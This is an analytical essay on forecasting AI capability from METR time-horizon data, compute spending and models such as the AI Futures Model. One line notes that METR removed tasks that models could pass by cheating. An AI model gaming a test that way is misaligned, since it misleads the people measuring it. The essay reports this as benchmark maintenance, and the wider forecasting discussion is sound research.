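Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's forecast of its spending to 2030, which the press had reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute roughly follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

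In a scenario that Whitfill and colleagues describe as primarily illustrative, AI reaches a one-month task horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests.

The second delay is longer because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown:

delay = doublings still needed when the slowdown begins × increase in the doubling time

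In a simplified version, horizons double every 7 months until January 2028 and every 28 months after that, so each later doubling takes 21 months longer. In January 2028 the 50% horizon must still double 1.9 times to reach one month, which makes the delay 1.9 × 21, or about 39 months. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, it must double 4.2 times, and the delay is 88 months, a little over seven years. *AI 2027* depended on the same arithmetic in reverse, since each doubling took less time than the last and distant targets therefore took little extra time to reach.

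The choice of reliability level matters more if progress slows. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* puts the delay from requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% at around a year on the long-run trend. In the simplified slowdown, the delay is more than five years.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues model diminishing returns by letting γ fall as compute grows, which fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (an R² of 0.972). The delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% then rises from two years to seven. They conclude that their main delay estimates are a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase. Lifland expected the doublings to get easier at long horizons, which would make the main estimates too long. The Llama and Qwen data can't settle this, because even the best of those models have horizons far shorter than the ones in dispute.

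### Researchers, AI labour and inference

The most important assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. Whitfill and colleagues chose it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they tested it by adding researchers to the second equation. With researchers included, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

That looks reassuring, but the result depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. The estimates in the appendix give labour about two-thirds of the weight in producing new algorithms and compute only one-third. Labour makes little difference to the slowdown because OpenAI's staff grows by only 1.6x a year. If AI systems did research too, the effective workforce could grow much faster. With the same estimates, and compute initially growing as fast as horizons, a workforce growing about 5.5x a year would fully cancel the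 halving of compute growth. (This formula lets researchers replace compute at a steady rate without limit, which is generous to labour.)

The study therefore assumes that there is no software-only singularity, forecasters' term for a process in which AI systems improve the algorithms that produce better AI systems and progress accelerates without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues state this assumption and say their model applies only until such a process begins. The AI Futures Model, which appeared soon afterwards, also derives task length from effective compute but lets AI speed up research.

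*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how a laboratory might pace its work, shows how much this choice matters. In its main scenario, research on the same compute is ten times as fast once AI outperforms top experts as it was when AI could first automate coding. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. The tenfold figure is an assumption, so it doesn't refute the compute-only rule. But a forecaster who accepts a similar figure would expect a compute slowdown in the 2030s to matter much less.

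Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from OpenAI alone, because OpenAI had the most data. They reconstructed its research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, then converted dollars to FLOP, partly by guessing which chips it used and how fully. Tom's Hardware reported figures from OpenAI's finance chief that support the steady growth in recent years, with the company's total computing power roughly tripling each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025. But the METR trend follows the best models from any developer, and several came from Anthropic. A slowdown in OpenAI's compute growth would delay the frontier by less if a competitor's compute kept growing.

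The compute figures leave out inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already spent $1.8 billion on inference compute in 2024, compared with $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research. If newer models have longer horizons partly because they use more compute on each task, the study wrongly attributes that gain to training and experiments. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that the extra compute per task accounts for less than half of recent progress. If so, the error may be modest.

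The premise of constant growth is also under strain, since METR reported in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months.

### OpenAI's revised compute plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the forecast that Whitfill and colleagues used. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* describes a projection, from the same quarter as that forecast, of over $9 billion in training costs for 2025 and up to $19 billion for 2026. By early 2026, OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training that year, around $65 billion in 2027, and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

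OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs* gives $121 billion for research computing in 2028. A weaker source, Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post quoting a press account, puts spending slightly higher in 2029 and below $100 billion in 2030 (the post has "million", evidently a slip). It also gives a lower figure for 2026, just over $25 billion, but with $32 billion for that year, the five years total about $440 billion, so the figures are consistent.

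The study's rule can convert this path into time horizons. The table sets c to 1 and assumes that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, an Epoch AI estimate that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*.

| Year | Training spending ($ billion) | Growth in compute | Implied horizon doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9 | | |
| 2026 | 32 | 5.3x | 5 months |
| 2027 | 65 | 3.0x | 7.5 months |
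| 2028 | 121 | 2.8x | 8 months |
| 2029 | Slightly over 121 | 1.5x | About 20 months |
| 2030 | Under 100 | At most 1.2x | At least 40 months |

Starting from 110 minutes in mid-2025, this path reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in early 2031, about two years earlier than in the study. If growth after 2030 stays at its 2029–2030 rate, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed, the path reaches a one-month horizon at 80% reliability around 2039, roughly two years later than their seven-year delay implies. If spending stayed level after 2029 instead of falling, that date would be about 2034. The long-range projection therefore depends heavily on the last year of a company's financial forecast, which is probably the least reliable part of that forecast.

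Later reports give only totals. In September 2025 OpenAI expected to spend about $350 billion on rented servers by 2030, plus $100 billion on reserve capacity, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 iTnews reported a new target of around $600 billion through 2030, and in July Mint reported that planned cloud spending had risen to $750 billion. Stan (2026) describes a company presentation from the same month that put the total at $856 billion, but this figure includes infrastructure and may not be comparable. Fortune (2025) reported $1.4 trillion before the study came out, but that figure covers commitments over eight years, so the lower totals since then don't mean that OpenAI has cut its plans.

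None of these totals separates research from inference year by year. The study's model leaves out inference, so extra spending on serving customers wouldn't change its projection. Extra spending on research would bring every milestone forward, and the distant ones would move most if the spending came after 2028, when growth nearly stops in the early 2026 forecast.

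## The faster trend since 2024 and what drove it

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons had grown at one steady rate since 2019. Kwa and colleagues had already suspected a faster rate from 2024. In January 2026, METR remeasured many of the recent models on a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, and still found the faster rate.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR also switched to different testing software, which barely changed the results.

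The table gives doubling times for the 50% horizon. The last column shows when the horizon would reach one month of work (167 hours) at each new rate, starting in November 2025 from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR now estimates at 320 minutes.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x | July 2028 |
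| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | February 2027 |

The start date matters this much because the results don't lie on one straight line. A line fitted from 2019 averages the slow early years with the fast recent ones. Starting in 2024 leaves out the slow years, but the line then depends on a handful of models released within two years of each other, so one odd result can change its slope. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024.

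The choice of tasks matters too. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. GPT-4 is near the middle of the full series, where lowering a point barely tilts the line, but it is at the start of the series since 2023, where the same change makes the line much steeper. This probably explains why the full-series rate stayed the same. (METR also kept its old results for the models from before 2023, which it did not test again.)

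OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 113 days apart in 2025. Their horizons on the old tasks were 94 and 138 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 204 days. On the new tasks they were 121 and 214 minutes, which implies 137 days. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. It considers the new suite better overall.

Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months, or about 122 days. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four. All three are closer to METR's rate since 2023 than to its rate since 2024. They are weak independent confirmation, because at least the Institute's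 figure is for METR's own measure.

### Did other measures speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing METR's horizons with three other measures. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to the earlier results and checked how well they predicted the following six months. Progress had sped up on METR's horizons, on Epoch's index of many benchmarks and on an index of mathematics tests. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

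The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It tests whether models can write working code in five attempts without outside tools, a setting developers haven't focused on in training. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Still, the three measures that did speed up mostly test mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

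The trend seems to have sped up a few months before the first reasoning model came out, which slightly weakens the idea that reasoning models caused the change. OpenAI released that model, o1-preview, in September 2024. When one forum user refitted METR's data thousands of times, each time leaving out a fifth of the models, the slope usually changed between February and May of that year. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning (RL) to improve coding in models that didn't reason at length, as many people guessed about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The refitting may also be too imprecise to date the change to within a few months. Epoch AI points out that heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived at about the same time, so a trend line can't separate their effects.

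### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model that improved without a larger training run. Each earlier whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run was probably smaller than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

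In Epoch AI's explanation, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later stage that includes RL. From around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training far more useful. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost much less because post-training was so small. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need only $20 million of pre-training with the same post-training. The tenfold saving is rough and varies between benchmarks.

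OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. RL needs many experiments, which take longer on a bigger model, and good training tasks, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5's weaker coding as "a big disaster". These explanations are inferences from outside OpenAI.

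METR's January table gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes but does not list GPT-4.5. The nearest substitute is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in the same month as GPT-4.5 and has a horizon of 60 minutes. GPT-5's results were very uneven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

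Little of the gain from GPT-4 to o3 came from larger final training runs. Epoch AI says that most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. By the slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimated, tripling training compute would make the horizon about two-thirds longer. In METR's new figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 121 minutes for o3, 35 times as long.

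These cases are evidence against forecasts based only on the size of the final training run. They are weaker evidence against the rule proposed by Whitfill and colleagues, because that rule uses all of a company's research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's training run was small.

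### Why RL could grow so quickly

In RL on coding tasks, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. The model can learn to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes. In Ord's chain-of-steps picture, a model that makes fewer unrecovered mistakes per hour of work has a longer horizon, even if it has gained no new knowledge.

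RL also makes extra inference compute useful, because models learn to reason productively for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that RL lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference.

Weaker returns from pre-training gave developers another reason to switch. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) mentions reports that developers were running out of good text, though the public evidence was also consistent with returns simply diminishing.

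Because RL compute started low, it could grow much faster than total compute, but only for a while. Suppose pre-training uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total only from 101 units to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third to 1,100, five and a half times as much. One estimate cited by Epoch AI has RL compute growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate a developer would go through all three increases in a year. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected that growth to last little more than another year, after which developers would probably return to larger training runs. It expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

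*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, bases a forecast on this limit. It puts the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. Two years at that rate give 6.9 doublings, compared with 3.4 at the old seven-month rate, so horizons ended up roughly ten times longer than they would have been. The extra growth equals about two years of progress at the old rate, and the post says developers got it essentially "for free" because their compute costs grew no faster than before. It predicts that the pace will fall back once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute, because the same cheap increases will no longer be available.

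The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast also assumes that developers will find nothing else that is as cheap to scale up. The post concludes that AI progress depends less on compute than people had thought, because companies can discover new methods such as RL, which makes a return to a doubling time of exactly seven months less certain. The post also acknowledges that better tools or AI help with research could speed up progress instead.

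### How much came from inference spending?

"For free" also leaves out the cost of running the models. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the benefit of RL comes from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude Sonnet model that he assumes Anthropic built it from. If B is the older model's score, R is the reasoning model's score, and each depends on the number of tokens used, the total gain splits in two:

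gain = [R(short) − B(short)] + [R(long) − R(short)]

"Short" is the number of tokens the older model used. The first bracket is the benefit of RL when both models write equally long answers, and the second is the benefit of letting the reasoning model write more.

| Test | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Gain from longer reasoning (percentage points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
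| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier divided the gain about equally. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched off, but the newer model's answers were still about twice as long, and Ord's method corrects for that difference in length.

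The second gain was available only because RL had taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens, so his percentages don't show how much of the improvement each factor caused. They are more useful for showing who pays, since the developer pays for RL once and users pay for long answers every time. The percentages come from a single pair of models answering exam-style questions, which are quite different from METR's tasks.

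In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that RL itself gives poor returns. On OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 100², or 10,000, times more RL compute. Epoch AI agrees that scaling inference often takes fewer resources than scaling RL, but it doubts the 10,000 figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts had few data points, and a better RL method in another study more than doubled the slope.

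Epoch AI also thinks high running costs may not last. It estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. This helps people who can wait a year for a given ability, but it doesn't make the newest abilities cheap at release.

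Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that a rising bill can have two causes. The cost of an AI completing a task can be written as

AI cost = human hours × human hourly wage × cost ratio

where the cost ratio is the AI's cost as a fraction of the human's. If a model moves from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks at the same ratio, its bill doubles, but so does the bill for a person. Progress of this kind can continue. A rising cost ratio can't, because AI work stops being worth buying at some point. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He illustrated the argument with invented data, so it still needed a test.

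METR's records offer one, but when Ord asked METR for its costs, it warned him that plotting them was less simple than it sounded. He found moderate evidence that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising quickly among the best models. A later analysis of individual test runs found no upward trend, with successful runs near each model's 50% horizon costing about 3% of what a person would. When the analyst counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price, horizons still doubled about every three months.

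The disagreement comes mostly from the method. Ord divided the budget a model needed to reach its full horizon by the length of that horizon, but much of that budget went on tasks longer than the horizon, which inflates the hourly cost. Counting only successful runs biases the cost downward, since a model may succeed mainly on the cheap tasks, but including the failures still produced no upward trend. On METR's tasks the evidence favours Greenblatt. Ord's case is stronger for exam questions, where the tasks stay the same size and more is spent on each one.

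### Forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In August 2025, Greenblatt forecast steady progress somewhat faster than the long-run trend. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that, before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability, horizons would double twice as fast as he expected. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

| Forecast | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) | Growth starts to slow | Doubling time back to seven months |
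| Ord (February 2026) | RL and inference scaling soon start to run out | Appreciable slowdown begins |
| Greenblatt (August 2025) | Doubling time of about 170 days | The same, reaching two-week horizons around the end of the year |
| *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* (2025) | Closer to the recent fast trend than the long-run one | The same |

Ord gave his view in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* and added that gains from pre-training were already slowing. The last forecast in the table, from *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, has done well so far. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results on a personal dashboard, lists doubling times of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days overall, with models up to April 2026. Those figures show no slowdown, although a line fitted to three years of data would take a while to show one. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought they saw a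 slowdown after o3 in the 80% horizons, but they were judging a few points by eye. By May METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its tests can't establish what happened after that.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found signs of faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period began in March 2024, so it already included most of the earlier speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. With great uncertainty, it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check this. METR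 also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the unreleased models show a lasting change of pace, though he notes that the public models alone could show just a single jump at Claude Mythos. If he and METR are right, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected in 2026 did not happen at Anthropic. The argument about RL could still be correct, because help from AI may have made up for weaker returns to RL.

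However, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI on real research tasks that AI completes inside the company. The length of tasks completed at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

Differences in the kind of work being measured could explain much of this conflict. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. We would expect this uneven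 pattern if RL caused much of the speed-up, because RL works best where a computer can check the answer.

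## The AI Futures Model: task length as a function of effective compute

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timelines models from *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, which links compute and task length more explicitly than any earlier forecast. In the model, effective compute grows from year to year, and the forecasters use METR's task-length trend to estimate how much of it an automated coder needs.

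An automated coder is an AI that can take over all of a leading AI company's coding. It qualifies if such a company today, with no human coders and the AI running on 5% of its computing power, would code as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* also had to work 30 times faster than the best engineer, so an automated coder should come first.

Unlike the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the AI Futures Model lets AI speed up research, and its forecast depends partly on how much.

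### The loop from compute to software

The model gives fixed shares of the company's compute to training, experiments and running AI coders.

Coding consists of many tasks, and the fraction AI can do follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve when plotted against orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. Human coders concentrate on what AI can't do yet. One coding task is a poor substitute for another, so a company that has automated 90% of its coding still has to wait for the other 10%. Adding coders in parallel also brings diminishing returns, so multiplying coding labour by ten has only about the effect of tripling it.

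Coding labour L and experiment compute C together determine how many useful experiments the company can run:

X = (a × C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − a) × L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ)

The parameter a sets the relative importance of compute, the exponents 0.65 and 0.5 express diminishing returns, and ρ is about −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor. The forecasters' 90% interval for that factor is 2x to 201x.

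Research effort R is X multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort then improves software efficiency S, and with it effective compute E:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

E = training compute × S

More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding, which speeds up software research and so raises effective compute further. This feedback was still weak at the end of 2025, when AI was speeding up software research by only about 1.1x under Lifland's settings.

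The equation for S has the same form as the one Whitfill and colleagues used. It gives software a growth rate of R / S^β, so doubling research effort once speeds up software progress only temporarily. Effort has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

### Finding the compute requirement

Cotra used comparisons with biology to estimate how much effective compute would be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence, and considers METR's the best available.

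METR plots time horizons against release dates. The forecasters estimate how effective compute grew over the same period and plot the horizons against effective compute instead. They extend this new curve to find the effective compute at which AI would reach the horizon they think an automated coder needs. Then they adjust the automation curve so that AI can do all coding tasks at that amount of effective compute, and so that the curve matches their estimate of how much AI helps coders today.

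In the AI Futures Model, GPT-5 has about 4 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4. In METR's newer figures, the 50% horizon is 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a difference of 5.9 doublings. Each doubling therefore took about 0.68 OOMs, or 4.7 times as much effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues got a similar figure, 4.6, from small open models. Some of that agreement may be luck, since nobody can measure GPT-5's effective compute directly.

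Three parameters do most of the work in the extrapolation:

| Parameter | Setting in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Present doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months |
| Doubling difficulty growth factor, d | Below 1 in the median case, so each doubling is easier than the last |
| 80% horizon an automated coder needs | 3 years (Kokotajlo), about 130 years (Lifland) |

If the next doubling takes x OOMs of effective compute, and each later one takes d times as many OOMs as the one before, then n doublings take

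x × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

This is the series from *AI 2027* with OOMs in place of months. Solving for the horizon H after a gain of G OOMs gives

H = H₀ × (1 − (1 − d) × G / x)^(ln 2 / ln d)

As d approaches 1, this becomes H₀ × 2^(G/x), the power law that Whitfill and colleagues found. For d below 1, the horizon becomes infinite when G reaches x / (1 − d). If x is 0.68 and d is 0.9, for example, that happens after 6.8 more OOMs.

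Counting effective compute in OOMs separates two questions that *AI 2027*'s model had mostly combined. The curve determines how much effective compute an automated coder needs, and the loop determines how quickly the company reaches that amount. A chip shortage would delay every doubling without changing the amount needed.

The conversion from dates to effective compute contained an error, though. The forecasters assumed that AI had not sped up progress to date. Once AI began to help noticeably, this assumption made them underestimate the effective compute behind the observed trend, and therefore how much an automated coder would need. The AI Futures Project corrected the error in August 2026.

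### Why doublings might get easier

The AI Futures Project has used a toy model to explain why it expects d to be below 1. Suppose that a person who spends t hours on a task reaches a performance of h₀ + h × t, and an AI reaches a₀ + a × t. The AI starts ahead because it can do more off the top of its head (a₀ is larger than h₀), but the person gains more from each hour (h is larger than a). Their performance is equal at

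t = (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a)

The AI is better on shorter tasks and the person is better on longer ones, so this crossing point serves as the AI's horizon. If the head start a₀ − h₀ and the person's rate h both equal 1, then as the AI's rate a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the horizon goes from 2 hours to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. When a reaches 1, the AI gains as much per hour as the person does, so the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite.

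One reader of the model objected that such arguments are about the measuring scale, and that defining a horizon so that it eventually becomes infinite doesn't make AI itself improve any sooner. The reply was that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI is an automated coder, so the horizon trend is a sensible way to set the requirement.

The toy model partly supports both sides. Steady improvement in a produces the accelerating horizon, so the acceleration doesn't mean that the AI's underlying progress is speeding up. But someone who extends the early horizons at a constant doubling time will still predict the crossing too late. The objection matters most when a forecaster picks the required horizon separately from the shape of the curve. A three-year horizon means something different if horizons are about to become infinite than if they will keep doubling at a steady pace, so changing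 d while holding the requirement fixed can be misleading. Kokotajlo accepts that this applies to his own settings.

### How far the date moves

With Kokotajlo's settings, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2029. When he switched to exponential growth and kept his other settings, the median moved to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time, which is closer to the trend since 2024, gave 2030. A reader who switched to exponential growth on the project's website got 2042.

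A simplified calculation shows why the answers vary so widely. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, about what the best models had in late 2025, and assumes that effective compute keeps growing at its present pace. For the shrinking doublings, it uses *AI 2027*'s rate of 10%, so d is 0.9. The waits are in months.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Constant, 5.5 months | Constant, 4 months | Shrinking from 5.5 months | Shrinking from 4 months |
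|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.0 | 66 | 48 | 39 | 29 |
| 3 years | 13.6 | 75 | 54 | 42 | 30 |
| 130 years | 19.0 | 104 | 76 | 48 | 35 |

Counting from December 2025, the constant 5.5-month doubling time reaches Kokotajlo's three-year requirement in early 2032. The full model reaches it in 2034, probably because compute growth slows before then and AI help doesn't make up for the slowdown. The four-month doubling time reaches it in mid-2030, in line with his result, because less of the slowdown happens before then.

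Lifland's requirement is 43 times longer than Kokotajlo's. That adds two and a half years if the doubling time stays at 5.5 months, but only about six months if it shrinks. If the reader who got 2042 used a requirement close to Lifland's, that would explain much of the difference from Kokotajlo's 2034.

Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range. He called METR's trend the best single source of evidence but was "quite nervous" about relying on it so much, partly because he didn't know whether an automated coder would need a horizon of one month or a hundred years.

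### Five years later than *AI 2027*

With Lifland's median settings and accelerating horizons, *AI 2027*'s time horizon model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder. The new model gives December 2031 for the same milestone. The AI Futures Project breaks down the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
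| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. First, *AI 2027*'s model left out diminishing returns to research. It implied that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast, whereas in the new equation the gain fades. Second, the old model overestimated AI's contribution in the years before the superhuman coder. Half of that overestimate came from the faulty formula for AI assistance, and the rest came from the old method of interpolating between the present and the milestone.

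About one of the five years came from the time-horizon parameters, and 0.6 of that was because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland expected. The rest came from better accounting for compute, staff and research. A forecaster who looked only at METR's graph would have missed most of the correction, which is a good reason to model the inputs. The correction also shows how much a forecast can depend on its equations. The forecasters say that improvements to the model changed their views more than the new evidence did.

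The five-year gap applies to Lifland's settings. With exponential growth, the old model gives September 2028, and the gap shrinks to three and a quarter years. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that his estimate had moved less, from about 2027 to 2029.

### After the automated coder

Once AI can do all the coding, time horizons keep rising in the model but no longer affect its forecast. Progress then depends mainly on compute and on how quickly AI acquires research taste.

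The forecasters assume that a researcher with the best taste in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median one. AI taste improves as a power of effective compute. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of taste, then with compute and coding held fixed the growth rate of software is proportional to

S^m / S^β = S^(m−β)

When m is larger than β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and progress accelerates without more chips. Under Lifland's settings, this had a 38% chance of happening. In his median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The company can still reach superintelligence in such runs as its compute grows, but more slowly.

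### The April 2026 revision

In December Kokotajlo attributed the fast growth in horizons since 2024 to a temporary surge in reinforcement learning. He thought the growth was more likely than not to slow within a year or two.

Three months later the fast trend had continued, and both forecasters moved their dates earlier. The forecasters also switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

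| Setting or result | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Present doubling time | 5.5 to 4 months | 5.5 to 4.5 months |
| Required 80% horizon | 3 years to 1 year | No change reported |
| Median for an automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |

In the simplified calculation where each doubling takes less time than the last, Kokotajlo's shorter initial doubling time cuts the wait from 42 months to 30. Cutting the required horizon to a third of its former length saves less than two more months, though it would save about six months if every doubling took the same time. So the prominent change to the required horizon probably mattered much less than the new doubling time, which was based on data.

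Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him. It is reasonable to learn from that impression, but doing so means he judged the model's ability partly by something other than its time horizon. If a forecaster shortens the requirement whenever a new model seems better than its score, the requirement comes to depend on his impressions.

The other evidence in the update came from outside METR's tests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. The forecasters also estimated that events were unfolding about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a pace that would lead to an automated coder in 2028. In August they added revenue and coding uplift to the model as alternative ways to estimate the compute requirement.

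### METR's simplified version

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original study, spent about 15 hours building it. He objected in particular to the AI Futures Model's sensitivity to time horizons. Changing d alone could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and Kwa doubted that time horizons were defined well enough to estimate d precisely.

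His model therefore leaves time horizons out. Effective compute determines directly what fraction f of AI research and development AI can do:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E₅₀))

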